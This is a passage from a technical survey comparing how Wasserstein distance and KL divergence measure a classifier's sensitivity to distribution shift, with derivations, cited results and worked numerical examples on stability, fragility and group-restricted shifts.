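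Exact rates are also hard to compute for a network, so Chu uses a looser version, the adversarial score, that combines layer by layer in the same way. The score improves on the Lipschitz bound for layers whose output levels off. For example, a sigmoid unit turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and its steepest slope is 1/4. If its input changes by 10, the Lipschitz bound allows the output to change by 2.5, which is more than the unit's whole range, while Chu's score allows 0.987. Chu derives similar improvements for tanh units, for softmax (the step that turns scores into probabilities), and for the normalisation and attention layers of modern networks.

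However, the adversarial score equals the Lipschitz line for ReLU units, linear layers and cross-entropy loss. The computable version is therefore no improvement on that line for a plain ReLU classifier trained on cross-entropy, one of the most common designs.

Chu's numerical comparison of the three methods uses a regression task, not classification. A small network with tanh units learned to predict the travel time to the centre of Madrid from the coordinates of 1,000 points on the road network. All three estimates of the network's sensitivity rose as the training loss fell. Chu's score stayed below the Lipschitz bound and fluctuated less during training than the gradient norm. The gradient norm can be above or below the true worst case, so it does not guarantee a bound. These results cover only shifts of up to 0.001 and a two-input network whose tanh units favour the new method. Chu's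 classification experiment, on handwritten digits, instead tests whether the gap between training and test accuracy grows with the size of the network. How much tighter the certificates are for image classifiers has not yet been measured.

### Second-order expansions

Gradient norms are cheap enough for large networks, so it would help to know how far to trust them as d grows. The gradient formula gives the slope of the curve at zero and treats the curve as a straight line from there. Sauldubois (2026), in *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, published in September 2026, derives the next term. For a fixed classifier with a single input feature it reads

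C(d) = d · (q-norm of the gradient) + (d²/2) · E_P[ loss″(x) · T(x)² ] + smaller terms

where loss″ is the curvature of the loss and T(x) is the distance that each point moves per unit of budget in Bartl and colleagues' worst shift. The first-order shift is thus good enough to compute the second-order term. Bartl and colleagues already had an upper bound of second order, under a limit on the curvature, and Sauldubois turns it into an equality.

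In a numerical example with a loss that depends on the whole distribution, rather than a classifier's loss, the first-order approximation was clearly off once d passed 0.25, while the second-order one stayed close. Sauldubois also used the expansion as a starting point for a neural network that searches for the worst shift, which shortened the search considerably. Sauldubois describes even the third-order term as hardly tractable.

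The conditions are restrictive for classification. No single data point may have positive probability, which excludes a finite test set. The loss must also be concave where the data lie, but cross-entropy on a linear classifier is convex in the input. The gradient formula overstates the worst case where the loss is concave, which is the safe direction, and understates it where the loss is convex.

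In the two-class example under order infinity, where the worst shift moves every point by d towards the wrong side, a Taylor expansion shows the size of the gradient formula's error. For a shift of 0.2, the formula estimates that cross-entropy loss rises by 0.090. The second-order term adds 0.009, which brings the estimate to 0.099 and matches the exact value to three decimal places. An engineer who could tolerate a rise of 0.099 and relied on the gradient alone would estimate the classifier's stability as 0.22 instead of 0.20.

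## Theory: sensitivity when shift is measured by KL divergence

A shift of finite KL divergence can only change how often existing points occur. For a test set of 1,000 examples, every such shift is a reweighting of those examples, so how steeply the loss rises between them makes no difference. A classifier is sensitive under KL divergence when its loss varies a lot from example to example, because a shift can then put more weight on the examples with high loss.

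Bartl and colleagues consider this very restrictive, because meaningful results then require extra assumptions that the data can rarely justify. Namkoong and colleagues think it matters less than it seems, because their measure needs only the distribution of the losses, and it is often natural to model losses as having a long, continuous range.

### The worst shift of a given size

Pick a positive number β and multiply the probability of every data point by e^(β · loss). Dividing by the average of these factors, M(β) = E_P[e^(β · loss)], makes the probabilities add up to one again:

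Q_β(z) = P(z) · e^(β · loss(z)) / M(β)

This is exponential tilting. To see why it gives the worst shift, take any other distribution Q and split the ratio Q/P into Q/Q_β times Q_β/P. Taking logarithms and averaging under Q gives

KL(Q||P) = KL(Q||Q_β) + β · E_Q[loss] − ln M(β)

The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero only if Q is Q_β. So any other Q that lies no further from P than Q_β does must have a lower expected loss. Raising β from zero gives increasingly large shifts, each the worst of its size, which trace out the worst-case loss curve. Lam reaches the same result with a Lagrange multiplier, which equals 1/β. He also proves that for small d exactly one β gives a shift of size d, provided the loss is not constant and M(β) is finite for some positive β.

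Suppose two classifiers are tested on the same four examples. The steady one has a loss of 0.2 on every example, and the lopsided one has losses of 0, 0, 0 and 0.8, so both average 0.2. For the lopsided classifier, β = 0.735 multiplies the weight of the fourth example by 1.8 and leaves the other three unchanged. After rescaling, the fourth example's share rises from 25% to 37.5% and the expected loss rises from 0.2 to 0.3. The KL divergence of this shift is 0.375 · ln(1.5) + 0.625 · ln(0.833) = 0.038, the smallest divergence that can raise the loss to 0.3. At a divergence of ln 4, or 1.39, all the weight is on the fourth example and the loss reaches its maximum of 0.8.

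For the steady classifier, tilting multiplies all four weights by the same factor, so the distribution doesn't change. Any reweighting of the four examples leaves the classifier's average loss at 0.2.

### Stability and the probability of rare averages

The same identity gives stability. If Q has an expected loss of at least y, its divergence from P is at least β · y − ln M(β), whichever β ≥ 0 one picks. The best β makes this bound exact:

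stability at y = max over β ≥ 0 of { β · y − ln E_P[ e^(β · loss) ] }

The formula is due to Donsker and Varadhan. It holds for any y between the current loss and the highest loss that occurs, and for larger y the stability is infinite. For the lopsided classifier and y = 0.3, it gives 0.735 · 0.3 − ln(1.2) = 0.038 again.

Namkoong and colleagues estimate stability by replacing P with the losses on a test set and finding the best β by binary search. This doesn't require access to the inputs or the model's internals. The estimate becomes less precise as y moves into the tail of the losses. For some loss distributions, stability has a closed form. For example, if the loss is exponentially distributed with mean 1, doubling the expected loss requires a KL divergence of at least 1 − ln 2, or about 0.307, and the shifted distribution that reaches this minimum is exponential with mean 2.

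The expression in the dual is also the central quantity of large deviations theory, which studies how unlikely it is that an average is far from its mean. If we draw m examples from P, with no shift, the probability that their average loss is y or more falls roughly like e^(−m · stability). For the lopsided classifier and 100 draws, this gives a bound of e^(−3.8), or 2.2%, on the probability of an average loss of 0.3 or more. The true probability is about 0.3%, because the exponential is an upper bound that leaves out a more slowly changing factor. With 200 draws the bound is 0.05%.

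This gives a KL figure a concrete meaning. A stability of 0.038 means that a batch of 100 examples from the original distribution would rarely look, by chance, like a sample from a distribution shifted by that much. It isn't the probability that such a shift will happen, because real shifts can have causes other than sampling chance, such as a hospital starting to admit older patients.

In *The s-value*, Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2023) use the same dual to compute their own measure. The s-value of an average is the minimum over λ of E_P[e^(λZ)], where Z is the variable being averaged and λ may be negative. If Z is the loss minus y, the s-value is e^(−stability), which is 0.96 for the lopsided classifier at 0.3. For a normal variable it is e^(−μ²/2σ²), so a mean one standard deviation from zero has an s-value of 0.61 and a mean three standard deviations away has 0.011. If Z is always positive,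 no reweighting can bring its average to zero and the s-value is 0. Gupta and Rothenhäusler point to reference values that Devaux and Egami compiled from survey data sets, which are one way to decide whether a given value is large.

### Lam's formula for small shifts

*Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) shows that as β grows, the expected loss under the tilted distribution rises at a rate equal to the variance of the loss. Write V for the variance under P. Near β = 0, the loss has then risen by about β · V. The KL divergence is about β² · V/2 at that point, since its rate of increase is β times the variance. Eliminating β leaves

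worst-case rise in loss ≈ √( 2 · KL · V )

Lam proves this and derives the next term, KL · κ/(3V), where κ is the average cubed deviation of the loss from its mean.

The steady classifier has V = 0 and the lopsided one has V = 0.12, although their average losses are identical. At a KL divergence of 0.038, the formula gives the lopsided classifier a rise in loss of 0.096. Its κ is 0.048, so the next term adds 0.005, for a total of 0.101. The exact rise is 0.100. When a few examples have very high losses, κ is positive and the variance alone underestimates the rise. The most helpful small shift lowers the loss by about as much as the most harmful one raises it.

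Gotoh and colleagues show that, under quite general conditions, a local sensitivity of this kind measures the spread of the loss. It is zero exactly when the loss is constant, doubles if every loss doubles, and does not change if every loss increases by the same amount. A classifier with a loss of 0.9 on every example therefore has a sensitivity of zero, so sensitivity is useful only alongside the expected loss.

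### Fragility and its tail bound

Setting β = 1/k in the identity shows that E_Q[loss] − k · KL(Q||P) is never more than k · ln M(1/k), and that the tilted distribution reaches this value. Fragility with target τ is therefore the k that solves

k · ln E_P[ e^(loss/k) ] = τ

The left side falls as k rises, so bisection finds the root, which exists if τ lies between the current loss and the highest loss. With a target of 0.3, the lopsided classifier has a fragility of 0.70. Cetinkaya and colleagues approximate fragility as half the variance divided by the gap between the current loss and the target, which gives 0.6. Adding the next term of their series gives 0.73. The steady classifier has a fragility of zero for any target of 0.2 or more.

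Cui and colleagues prove that fragility also limits how often large losses occur under P:

probability that the loss is at least θ ≤ e^( −(θ − τ)/k )

The proof uses Markov's inequality. The average of e^(loss/k) is e^(τ/k) by the definition of k, so the probability that the loss exceeds θ is at most e^(τ/k)/e^(θ/k). Fragility under KL divergence therefore describes the tail of the losses on current data as well as the classifier's behavior on future data.

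Cui and colleagues apply fragility to ranking error, which is a negative example's score minus a positive one's. In their example, two classifiers are each right on three examples out of four, but the second is more confident in its mistake. Both have an average ranking error of −0.3 and an AUC of 0.75, where AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Each classifier misranks one pair, the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.2. With a target of zero, their fragilities are 0.073 and 0.163. By the tail bound, at most 6.5% of the first classifier's pairs and at most 29% of the second's can be misranked by 0.2 or more. The true share for the second is 25%.

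The difference also appears with trained models. Cui and colleagues fitted a logistic regression and a random forest to 100 synthetic examples. Both had AUCs of about 0.904, but the logistic regression had a fragility of 0.211 and the forest 0.125, because the regression made more of its mistakes with high confidence.

### Why error rates defeat the measure

With 0-1 loss, e^(β · loss) is 1 for every correct prediction and e^β for every wrong one. If the error rate is ε, then M(β) = 1 − ε + ε · e^β, and nothing about the classifier enters the dual except ε. Solving for the best β gives

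stability at y = y · ln(y/ε) + (1 − y) · ln( (1 − y)/(1 − ε) )

In the two-class example with normal inputs, the move that raised the error from 15.87% to 21.19% had a KL divergence of 0.02. By the formula, the smallest divergence that can raise the error this much is 0.0098. The shift that achieves this minimum raises the weight of every misclassified example by a third and lowers the weight of every other example by 6%.

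Any classifier with an error rate of 15.87% has exactly this stability. One such classifier may make its mistakes close to the decision boundary, while another makes all of them on patients from one hospital. The second looks much more brittle, since a single change in where patients come from could greatly increase its error rate. The two are equally stable under KL divergence because a reweighting can put more weight on exactly the misclassified points, whether or not they have anything in common.

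For a fixed threshold, stability falls as ε rises, so ranking classifiers by the KL stability of their error rate is the same as ranking them by accuracy. Lam's formula has the same problem because the variance of a 0-1 loss, ε(1 − ε), depends only on the error rate. The formula gives every classifier with 15.87% error a local sensitivity of 0.517 per unit of √KL.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved the general version in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* It covers all f-divergences, a family that includes KL. Each f-divergence is the average under P of a convex function of Q/P. For any f-divergence and any shift size, the classifier with the lower error rate also has the lower worst-case error rate, unless the worst case has already reached 100%. Tuning a model by its worst-case error therefore leads to the same settings as ordinary validation.

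Hu and colleagues show that the same result mostly holds when training minimises a smooth loss such as cross-entropy instead of the error rate, as it usually does. If the training procedure could choose any classifier and knew P exactly, minimising the worst-case cross-entropy would again yield the classifier that is best for P. They acknowledge that these assumptions are strong. For limited models and finite data, they prove the weaker result that when the model outputs a single score, any solution of the robust problem is also a solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss.

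Logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the score, with its sign flipped for negative examples. If the worst-case KL tilt at the solution has β = 1, robust training is equivalent to minimising the average of e^loss, which is 1 + e^(−m). This is the exponential loss used in boosting, plus a constant. It gives more weight to badly misclassified examples, including mislabelled ones, than logistic loss does, but its target is still the best decisions for the training distribution.

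### Using a loss that registers confidence

Another option is to measure stability with a continuous loss such as cross-entropy, which usually differs between two classifiers with equal accuracy. The worst-case shift for cross-entropy increases the weight of confident mistakes more than that of other mistakes.

In the two-class example, the cross-entropy loss on a plus example is ln(1 + e^(−2x)), so at β = 1 the tilt multiplies the density of each plus input by 1 + e^(−2x). The original density is normal with mean +1, and multiplying it by e^(−2x) gives the normal density with mean −1. The worst shift therefore replaces half of the inputs in each class with inputs distributed like those of the other class. After this shift, inputs carry no information about labels. The shift has a KL divergence of 0.663 and raises the cross-entropy loss from 0.356 to 1.356. It also raises the error rate to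 50%, which a shift chosen to maximize the error rate could reach with a KL divergence of 0.314.

However, adjusting a classifier's confidence can lower its fragility without improving its decisions. Cui and colleagues showed this on synthetic data with known true probabilities. They started with a perfectly calibrated classifier, meaning one whose predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies, and moved every probability halfway towards 0.5. Accuracy stayed at 0.860 and AUC at 0.939. Fragility halved from 0.146 to 0.073, although the probabilities were now off by a root mean square of 0.195. Choosing a model by fragility alone would therefore favour the distorted classifier over the calibrated one.

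In their other experiments, fragility and calibration improved together because the models started out overconfident. Even there, average fragility differed little between models, ranging from 0.194 for logistic regression to 0.210 for the most overfitted model, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 across the 50 runs.

### Letting only chosen variables shift

The other reply restricts the shifts and keeps the error rate as the loss. The analyst picks variables Z that are likely to change, such as age or the hospital, and assumes that everything else keeps the same distribution given Z. A reweighting can then put more weight on values of Z where mistakes are common, but not on individual mistakes.

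Let R(Z) be the average loss of all examples that share a value of Z. If only the distribution of Z changes, the expected loss under Q is the average of R(Z) under Q, and the KL divergence between Q and P equals that between their distributions of Z. Every formula above therefore still holds with R(Z) in place of the loss. Lam makes this substitution for models with several sources of randomness, one of which is in doubt, and Gupta and Rothenhäusler prove the corresponding dual for what they call directional s-values.

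Suppose classifiers A and B are each wrong for 16% of patients, and half of the patients come from each of two hospitals. A is wrong for 16% of patients in both hospitals, while B is wrong for 4% in hospital 1 and 28% in hospital 2. If any reweighting of patients is allowed, both classifiers have a stability of 0.012 at an error threshold of 22%. If only the mix of hospitals can change, A never reaches 22%, so its stability is infinite. B reaches 22% when hospital 2's share grows to three quarters, which is a KL divergence of 0.131 from the original mix.

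Namkoong and colleagues use this version for the classifiers that predict healthcare use:

1. Choose Z. They took ten of the 396 input variables, among them gender, years of education, health status and Medicaid enrolment.
2. Record the 0-1 loss of the classifier on each test example.
3. Train a second model to predict that loss from Z. Its predictions are the estimates of R(Z).
4. Put these predictions into the dual formula in place of the losses and search for the best β.

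The second model is the least reliable part of the method, because it has to estimate R(Z), which nobody observes directly. The estimated stability is too high if the model smooths too much and misses the groups with high error, and too low if it fits noise.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler use the directional version to decide which data to gather. For example, to judge whether a job programme that worked in New York would work in Boston, they would compute an s-value for each characteristic of the participants, collect Boston data on the characteristics with the highest values, and reweight the New York results to match. They try this on a job programme from the 1970s with 722 randomly assigned participants, where the estimated gain in earnings was 820 with a standard deviation of 492.

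*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) presents a method in which the analyst chooses which variables may shift (mutable) and which may not (immutable). For a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the mutable variable might be whether doctors ordered a certain lab test, and the immutable ones might be the patients' demographics and whether they had sepsis. The analyst also sets a share of the population, say 39%, and the method looks for the subsample of that size with the highest average loss. It may select patients only by the mutable and immutable variables, and the immutable ones must have the same distribution in the subsample as in the whole population.

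One model predicts the loss from the mutable and immutable variables. A second model finds, for each combination of immutable values, the cutoff that 39% of predicted losses exceed. Patients above their cutoff form the subsample. The estimate of its average loss combines the predictions with a correction based on the selected patients' actual losses, so that errors in the two models largely cancel. To avoid overfitting, each model is fitted on different patients from those it is applied to.

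The share of the population selected sets the size of the shift. Selecting 39% multiplies no one's weight by more than 1/0.39, so the KL divergence is at most ln(1/0.39) = 0.94. Subbaswamy and colleagues tested the approach on a sepsis model from a hospital that ordered the lab test for 11% of emergency patients. A second hospital with similar patients ordered it for 23%, the same rate as in the worst 39% subsample at the first. The model's accuracy at the second hospital was close to the estimate for that subsample, which is encouraging but is only one comparison. They also stress that emergency department data can't be used to estimate how a model would do in intensive care, where things happen that the data don't contain.

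Restricting the shifts can never lower the stability, since it only removes candidates from the search. But the analyst may choose the wrong variables, and if something assumed to be fixed actually changes, the restricted stability will overstate the classifier's robustness.

### Letting only the mix of labels or groups shift

When Z takes only a few values, no second model is needed, because the test set gives the average loss in each group directly. Z can be the label itself. Suppose a spam filter misclassifies 5% of legitimate mail and 30% of spam, and 20% of the mail is spam, so its overall error rate is 10%. If only the proportion of spam can change, the error rate reaches 17.5% when half the mail is spam, which is a KL divergence of 0.223 from the original distribution. If the shift can reweight individual emails freely, a KL divergence of 0.026 is enough to reach the same error rate.

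Hu and colleagues propose to repair robust training by guarding only against changes in the proportions of groups within the data. The user sorts the training data into these groups by label, subcategory, or the time and place of collection. Under KL divergence, the worst-case mix multiplies each group's weight by an exponential of its average loss. For the closely related Pearson divergence, they show that the worst-case error at small shifts is the ordinary error plus √d times the standard deviation of the error rates across groups. They suggest the second term as a measure of sensitivity.

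Their experiments used linear models on eight data sets and a shift size of 0.5 in KL divergence. These are the error rates on two of them when the groups were the labels:

| Training method | Adult: ordinary error | Adult: worst label mix | Handwritten digits: ordinary error | Handwritten digits: worst label mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3% | 30.4% | 10.0% | 14.4% |
| Robust to any reweighting | 15.4% | 30.4% | 11.5% | 15.9% |
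| Robust to label mix only | 18.7% | 19.1% | 12.7% | 13.8% |

On the adult data, training against every reweighting gave the same result as ordinary training, as the theory predicts. Restricting the shifts greatly improved worst-case performance but made performance on unshifted data 3.4 percentage points worse. The restricted method had the lowest worst-case error on seven of the eight data sets and tied with ordinary training on the eighth.

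The ensemble of Cetinkaya and colleagues averages the predicted probabilities of eight language models, with weights chosen to lower label-mix fragility. The loss is the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label. For each class, this loss is a quadratic function of the weights, and one pass over the data is enough to compute its coefficients. The method then repeats four steps until the weights settle. It computes the loss of each class under the current weights. It finds the fragility k for the chosen target from the first terms of a series instead of by a search. It multiplies each class's share by e^(loss/k) to get the worst label mix. Finally, it picks new weights that lower the loss on that mix without moving too far from the old ones.

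They then tested the ensemble on film reviews with five sentiment labels, using only reviews from the class that the models found hardest, which is the kind of shift the method is designed for. The ensemble classified 36.3% of them correctly, against 32.5% for the best competing method and 28.3% for weights chosen by average loss. On news headlines from later years than the training data, where more than the label mix may have changed, it beat the next best method by 0.4 percentage points. The target also affected accuracy on the film reviews, where a higher one raised it under severe shift, up to a point, and lowered it when there was no shift.

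## Theory: how the choice of distance changes the verdict on a classifier

A classifier can be robust to shifts measured by one distance and sensitive to shifts measured by the other, because sensitivity under Wasserstein distance depends on how steeply the loss rises as inputs move, while sensitivity under KL divergence depends on how much the loss varies between existing cases.

### Two classifiers that swap places

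Suppose a test set has four examples, two "plus" and two "minus", each with two numerical features. The first feature is 0.05 for each plus and −0.05 for each minus. The second is 20 for one plus, −20 for each minus, and −0.43, on the wrong side of zero, for the other plus. The narrow classifier's score is 30 times the first feature only, and the wide classifier's score is 0.5 times the second only. Both convert the score to a probability of "plus" with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)).

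| | Narrow classifier | Wide classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss on the four examples | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.81 |
| Average loss | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Local sensitivity, order-2 Wasserstein distance | 5.5 | 0.14 |
| Local sensitivity, per unit of √KL | 0 | 0.49 |

The narrow classifier makes no mistakes, and no reweighting of the four examples changes its average loss. But if each example moves 0.05 towards the boundary, the loss rises to 0.69, and any further move in that direction makes every answer wrong. A move of the same size raises the wide classifier's loss by less than 0.004. The wide classifier is more sensitive to an increase in the share of cases like the fourth, which can raise its loss to 0.81.

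Bartl and colleagues compare the two formulas, including in the extreme case where the reference distribution is a single data point. The Wasserstein sensitivity is then the slope of the loss at that point. The KL formula doesn't apply, because a single point leaves nothing to reweight.

The two measures sometimes have the same worst-case shift. If the inputs are normally distributed with variance 1 and the loss is linear in the input, the worst shift under both KL and order-2 Wasserstein distance moves every input by the same amount. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) notes that the worst case under KL has a closed form here. For this normal distribution, Talagrand's inequality also bounds the order-2 distance by √(2 · KL), so a shift that is small in KL is small in Wasserstein distance too. But a shift that is small in Wasserstein distance can have infinite KL, because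 a tiny move can put mass on a single value. On a finite test set, a shift that is small in either measure can be large in the other. For instance, doubling the weight of one example is a small change in KL but can be a large one in Wasserstein distance if the example lies far from the rest.

### The price of one shift under each measure

In the two-class example, where the inputs follow N(+1, 1) and N(−1, 1), moving both classes 0.2 towards the boundary raises the error from 15.87% to 21.19%. The table compares this uniform shift with the smallest shift that causes the same error, and gives the highest error that any shift as large as the uniform one can cause.

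| Measure | Size of the uniform shift | Smallest shift with the same error | Ratio of the two | Highest error at the uniform shift's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein, order 1 | 0.2 | 0.0055 | 36 | 51.5% |
| Wasserstein, order 2 | 0.2 | 0.027 | 7.4 | 38.1% |
| Wasserstein, order infinity | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 21.2% |
| KL divergence | 0.02 | 0.0098 | 2.0 | 23.6% |

Part of the gap between 36 and 2 arises because KL grows with the square of a small shift. On the scale of √KL the ratio is 1.4. The last column doesn't depend on this scaling, and the gap remains there. If we knew only that the data had moved by 0.2 in order-1 Wasserstein distance, we would have to allow for an error rate of 51.5%, which is worse than tossing a coin. If we knew only that the KL divergence was 0.02, we would have to allow for 23.6%, which is close to the true figure.

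The KL worst case is close to the true error here because the two classes overlap. The uniform shift makes inputs on the wrong side of the boundary more common, and there are already enough of them that reweighting has much the same effect. The KL worst case isn't always the milder one, though. If each class had a standard deviation of 0.25, the same shift of 0.2 would raise the error from 0.003% to 0.07%. Its KL divergence would be 0.32, and other shifts with that divergence can raise the error to 5%, about 70 times the error this shift causes.

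Irrelevant features raise the worst-case error under every measure. Suppose the inputs in the original example have 99 further independent features with variance 1, which the classifier ignores and whose means also shift by 0.2. The error is still 21.2%, but the KL divergence is now 100 × 0.02 = 2, and the Wasserstein distance of every order is 0.2 × √100 = 2. A shift of that size can raise the error to 100% under KL and under the order-1 and order-2 distances, and to 84% under order infinity. The distance includes changes in every feature, while the worst case assumes that the whole shift harms the classifier as much as possible. Letting only the relevant variables shift, as in the preceding section, avoids this.

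Critics often call worst-case methods too conservative. Gotoh and colleagues reply that this charge is hard to answer when researchers judge the methods by expected loss alone, which doesn't show the benefit of caution. Reporting sensitivity alongside expected loss shows that benefit. They add that the choice of distance determines which sensitivity a robust method reduces, and that a poor choice can produce a decision more fragile than the ordinary one. For example, someone choosing between the two classifiers by KL sensitivity would pick the narrow one, which gets every answer wrong after a drift of 0.06 in the first feature.

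### What each measure can represent

A shift can produce inputs that had zero probability before, as when a hospital replaces its scanner. Wasserstein distance depends on how far these inputs lie from the old ones, while KL divergence is infinite even if the change is slight.

A shift can also change the proportions of familiar cases. Suppose half of a model's patients come from a hospital where everyone is about 40, and half from one where everyone is about 70, and the older group grows to three quarters. The KL divergence is 0.131, and it would be the same if the groups were two years apart. With age as the only feature, the order-1 Wasserstein distance is 7.5 years, because a quarter of the patients have to be moved 30 years up the age scale. Making every patient 7.5 years older gives the same distance. If the distance between different labels is set to infinity, any change in the mix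 of labels, such as more spam in a filter's mail, makes the Wasserstein distance infinite.

The third possibility is that an old input gets a new label. Suppose newsletters are a tenth of all mail, and readers used to mark 5% of them as junk but now mark 60%. The KL divergence is 0.1 × [0.6 · ln(12) + 0.4 · ln(0.42)], or 0.114. If nobody had marked newsletters as junk before, it would be infinite. Wasserstein distance is finite in both cases only if the ground cost assigns a finite penalty to changing a label. The distance is then at most that penalty times the share of mail whose label changed, which is 0.055 in the first case. The data do not determine what the penalty should be.

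Some f-divergences, unlike KL, allow a shift to put probability on new points, meaning points that had zero probability before. *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues, 2023) splits any f-divergence into a part for reweighting old points and a fixed penalty for each unit of mass on new ones. The penalty is infinite for KL but finite for total variation, which adds up the absolute changes in probability. Because the penalty doesn't depend on where a new point lies, the worst shift puts the new mass where the loss is highest. Gotoh and colleagues find that the local sensitivity under total variation is the gap between the largest and smallest possible loss. With 0-1 loss, that gap is one for every classifier that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so this measure can't rank them.

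### Units

Only the Wasserstein ratio depends on the units of the inputs. Rescaling all inputs by the same factor doesn't change the ranking of classifiers that share those inputs, but rescaling a single feature can. Suppose the first feature of the four test examples is a length in metres and someone records it in centimetres instead. Its values become 5 and −5, and the narrow classifier needs a weight of 0.3 instead of 30 to make the same predictions. Its order-2 sensitivity falls from 5.5 to 0.055, below the wide classifier's 0.14, so the ranking reverses although neither classifier's predictions have changed.

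Choosing the units of the features means judging which moves are equally likely or equally serious. Sometimes there is good evidence for this judgement, such as the error ranges of two sensors. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation is a common default, but it assumes a feature that varies a lot between people will also drift a lot over time.

KL divergence, unlike Wasserstein distance, doesn't require choosing how to measure distance between inputs. *A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts* cites a result that leaves little alternative to KL for anyone who wants to avoid that choice. The result concerns distances, such as Wasserstein distance of order 1, that compare two distributions by the largest gap between their averages over some class of functions. If such a distance must stay the same under every reversible transformation of the inputs,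 it is in effect an f-divergence, the family that includes KL.

Because of that invariance, KL divergence doesn't reflect how far apart values are. An example in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2023) uses 51 possible values spread evenly from 0 to 10, then moves one of them further out. The KL divergence between the training and test distributions stays at 0.52, while the Wasserstein distance rises from 1.85 to 1.92. The true expected cost doesn't change, but the worst-case cost under KL rises substantially because a shift with the same divergence can now put weight on a more extreme value. The worst-case cost under Wasserstein distance changes much less.

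### The strongest case for each

For Wasserstein distance, the main argument is the objection of Bartl and colleagues that KL considers only the points in the sample. They add that any assumptions an analyst makes about what lies between the points are a new source of error. Their formula also needs weaker conditions. Lam's KL formula requires the average of e^(β · loss) to be finite for some positive β, which fails when very large losses are too common, as they often are in economic data. The Wasserstein formula requires only finite averages of ordinary powers. (On a finite test set both conditions hold automatically, so this matters for statements about the population.)

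The worst shift is far easier to compute under KL divergence, because it always has the same exponential form. The distributions within a given Wasserstein distance are much more varied, and the worst one is known only approximately, except in special cases.

The external-validity paper makes the best case for KL. It asks how much the people receiving a policy would have to differ from those in an experiment before the policy's average benefit fell below some level. KL excludes kinds of people who were not in the experiment, and the paper defends this because the experiment contains no evidence about them. If they were included, one could assume the policy affected them arbitrarily badly, and every finding would look fragile. The argument is weaker for classifiers, because an engineer can run a classifier on an input that has never occurred, and only the correct label is unknown. If the input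 is a slightly blurred copy of a labelled photograph, the original label is very likely still correct.

A shift with a larger KL divergence also takes fewer examples to detect, and the paper converts its figures into the sample size needed. By the standard approximation, a shift with a KL divergence of 0.02, like the uniform move, takes about ln(100)/0.02 = 230 examples for a good test to detect with a false-alarm rate of around 1%. The worst order-1 shift, which moves the inputs within 0.2 of the boundary exactly onto it, is easier to detect, even though its Wasserstein distance is only 0.0055. It puts one example in nineteen exactly on the boundary, where the reference distribution practically never puts any, so 55 examples are enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

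A third advantage of KL is that the divergence over all variables equals the divergence over some of them plus the average divergence of the rest given those. The paper uses this to judge whether a stability figure is large. For an experiment in Oregon that gave people health insurance by lottery, it compares the stability figures with how far other states differ from the Oregon participants. Census data cover race, gender, age, education and urban residence, but not the experiment's measure of health, so the paper adds 0%, 20% or 100% to the census divergence to allow for the missing variable. If a stability is 0.10 and another state differs by 0.06 on the census variables, the finding holds there with an allowance of 20% (0.072 in total) but may not with one of 100% (0.12).

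Yan, Zhou and Guo (2024), in *On the KL-Divergence-based Robust Satisficing Model*, use the same split to give a classifier two fragilities, one for changes in the mix of groups and one for changes within groups. They argue for KL on the grounds that Wasserstein distance suits geometric changes, such as distorted images, but not changes in the mix of labels, and that it is hard to compute for general losses. The spam filter example supports the first point, at least when points with different labels are treated as infinitely far apart.

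### Sampling error as a shift

A classifier faces distribution shift even when the data source stays the same, because its builders know the source only through a sample, whose distribution differs from the true one. If the distance between the two distributions were known, a sensitivity measure could bound the classifier's loss on new data from the same source.

For continuous data, the KL divergence from the true distribution to a sample is infinite, however large the sample, because the true distribution puts practically all its probability on values that the sample doesn't contain. Li and colleagues give this as their reason for using Wasserstein distance.

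KL does work if there are only a few possible cases, such as the labels or groups of the preceding section. Yan and colleagues use the fact that, with K possible cases and n examples, 2n times the divergence follows roughly a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. With ten cases and 1,000 examples, the divergence is then below 0.0085 with 95% probability. If a classifier has a fragility of 0.7, its true expected loss exceeds its target by at most 0.7 × 0.0085, or 0.006, with the same probability. In small samples, a possible case may not occur, which makes the divergence infinite again. Yan and colleagues then smooth the sample by giving every possible case a little extra weight, which keeps the divergence finite but biases it.

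Wasserstein distance is finite in both settings. Li and colleagues combine it with fragility in two steps. By the definition of fragility k, the loss under any distribution Q is at most the target plus k times the distance from the sample to Q. That distance is at most the distance from the sample to the true source plus the distance from the source to Q. So

expected loss under Q ≤ τ + k · W_1(sample, source) + k · W_1(source, Q)

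The middle term accounts for having only a sample, and the last accounts for the shift. This second step doesn't work for KL, since the divergence from one distribution to another can exceed the sum of the divergences from the first to a third and from the third to the second.

The middle term shrinks slowly when the data have many dimensions. If the data have m dimensions, with m above 2, and no very heavy tails, the expected Wasserstein distance between a sample of n examples and its source distribution falls like n^(−1/m). Halving that distance takes about eight times as many examples in three dimensions, 1,024 times as many in ten, and 10^236 times as many in 784, the number of pixels in a 28 by 28 image.

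The uncertainty about one classifier is far smaller. Ignoring constants, testing a fixed classifier on 10,000 fresh examples gives an error in its average loss of order n^(−1/2), or 0.01, in any number of dimensions, while the Wasserstein distance in ten dimensions is of order 0.4. The Wasserstein bound is much looser because it holds at once for every function with a limited slope, not just the classifier's loss.

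Li and colleagues find it reassuring that, in many dimensions, a fairly large shift does not make a classifier's bound noticeably worse. This is only because the term for sampling error is already so large.

### Why large thresholds are costly

Stability under KL has a different sampling problem. Its formula uses the average of e^(β · loss), estimated on the test set, and β grows with the unacceptable loss y. When β is large, a few examples with the highest losses make up most of the true average, and the test set may contain none of them. If y is above the highest loss in the test set, the estimated stability is infinite, even if the true stability is finite.

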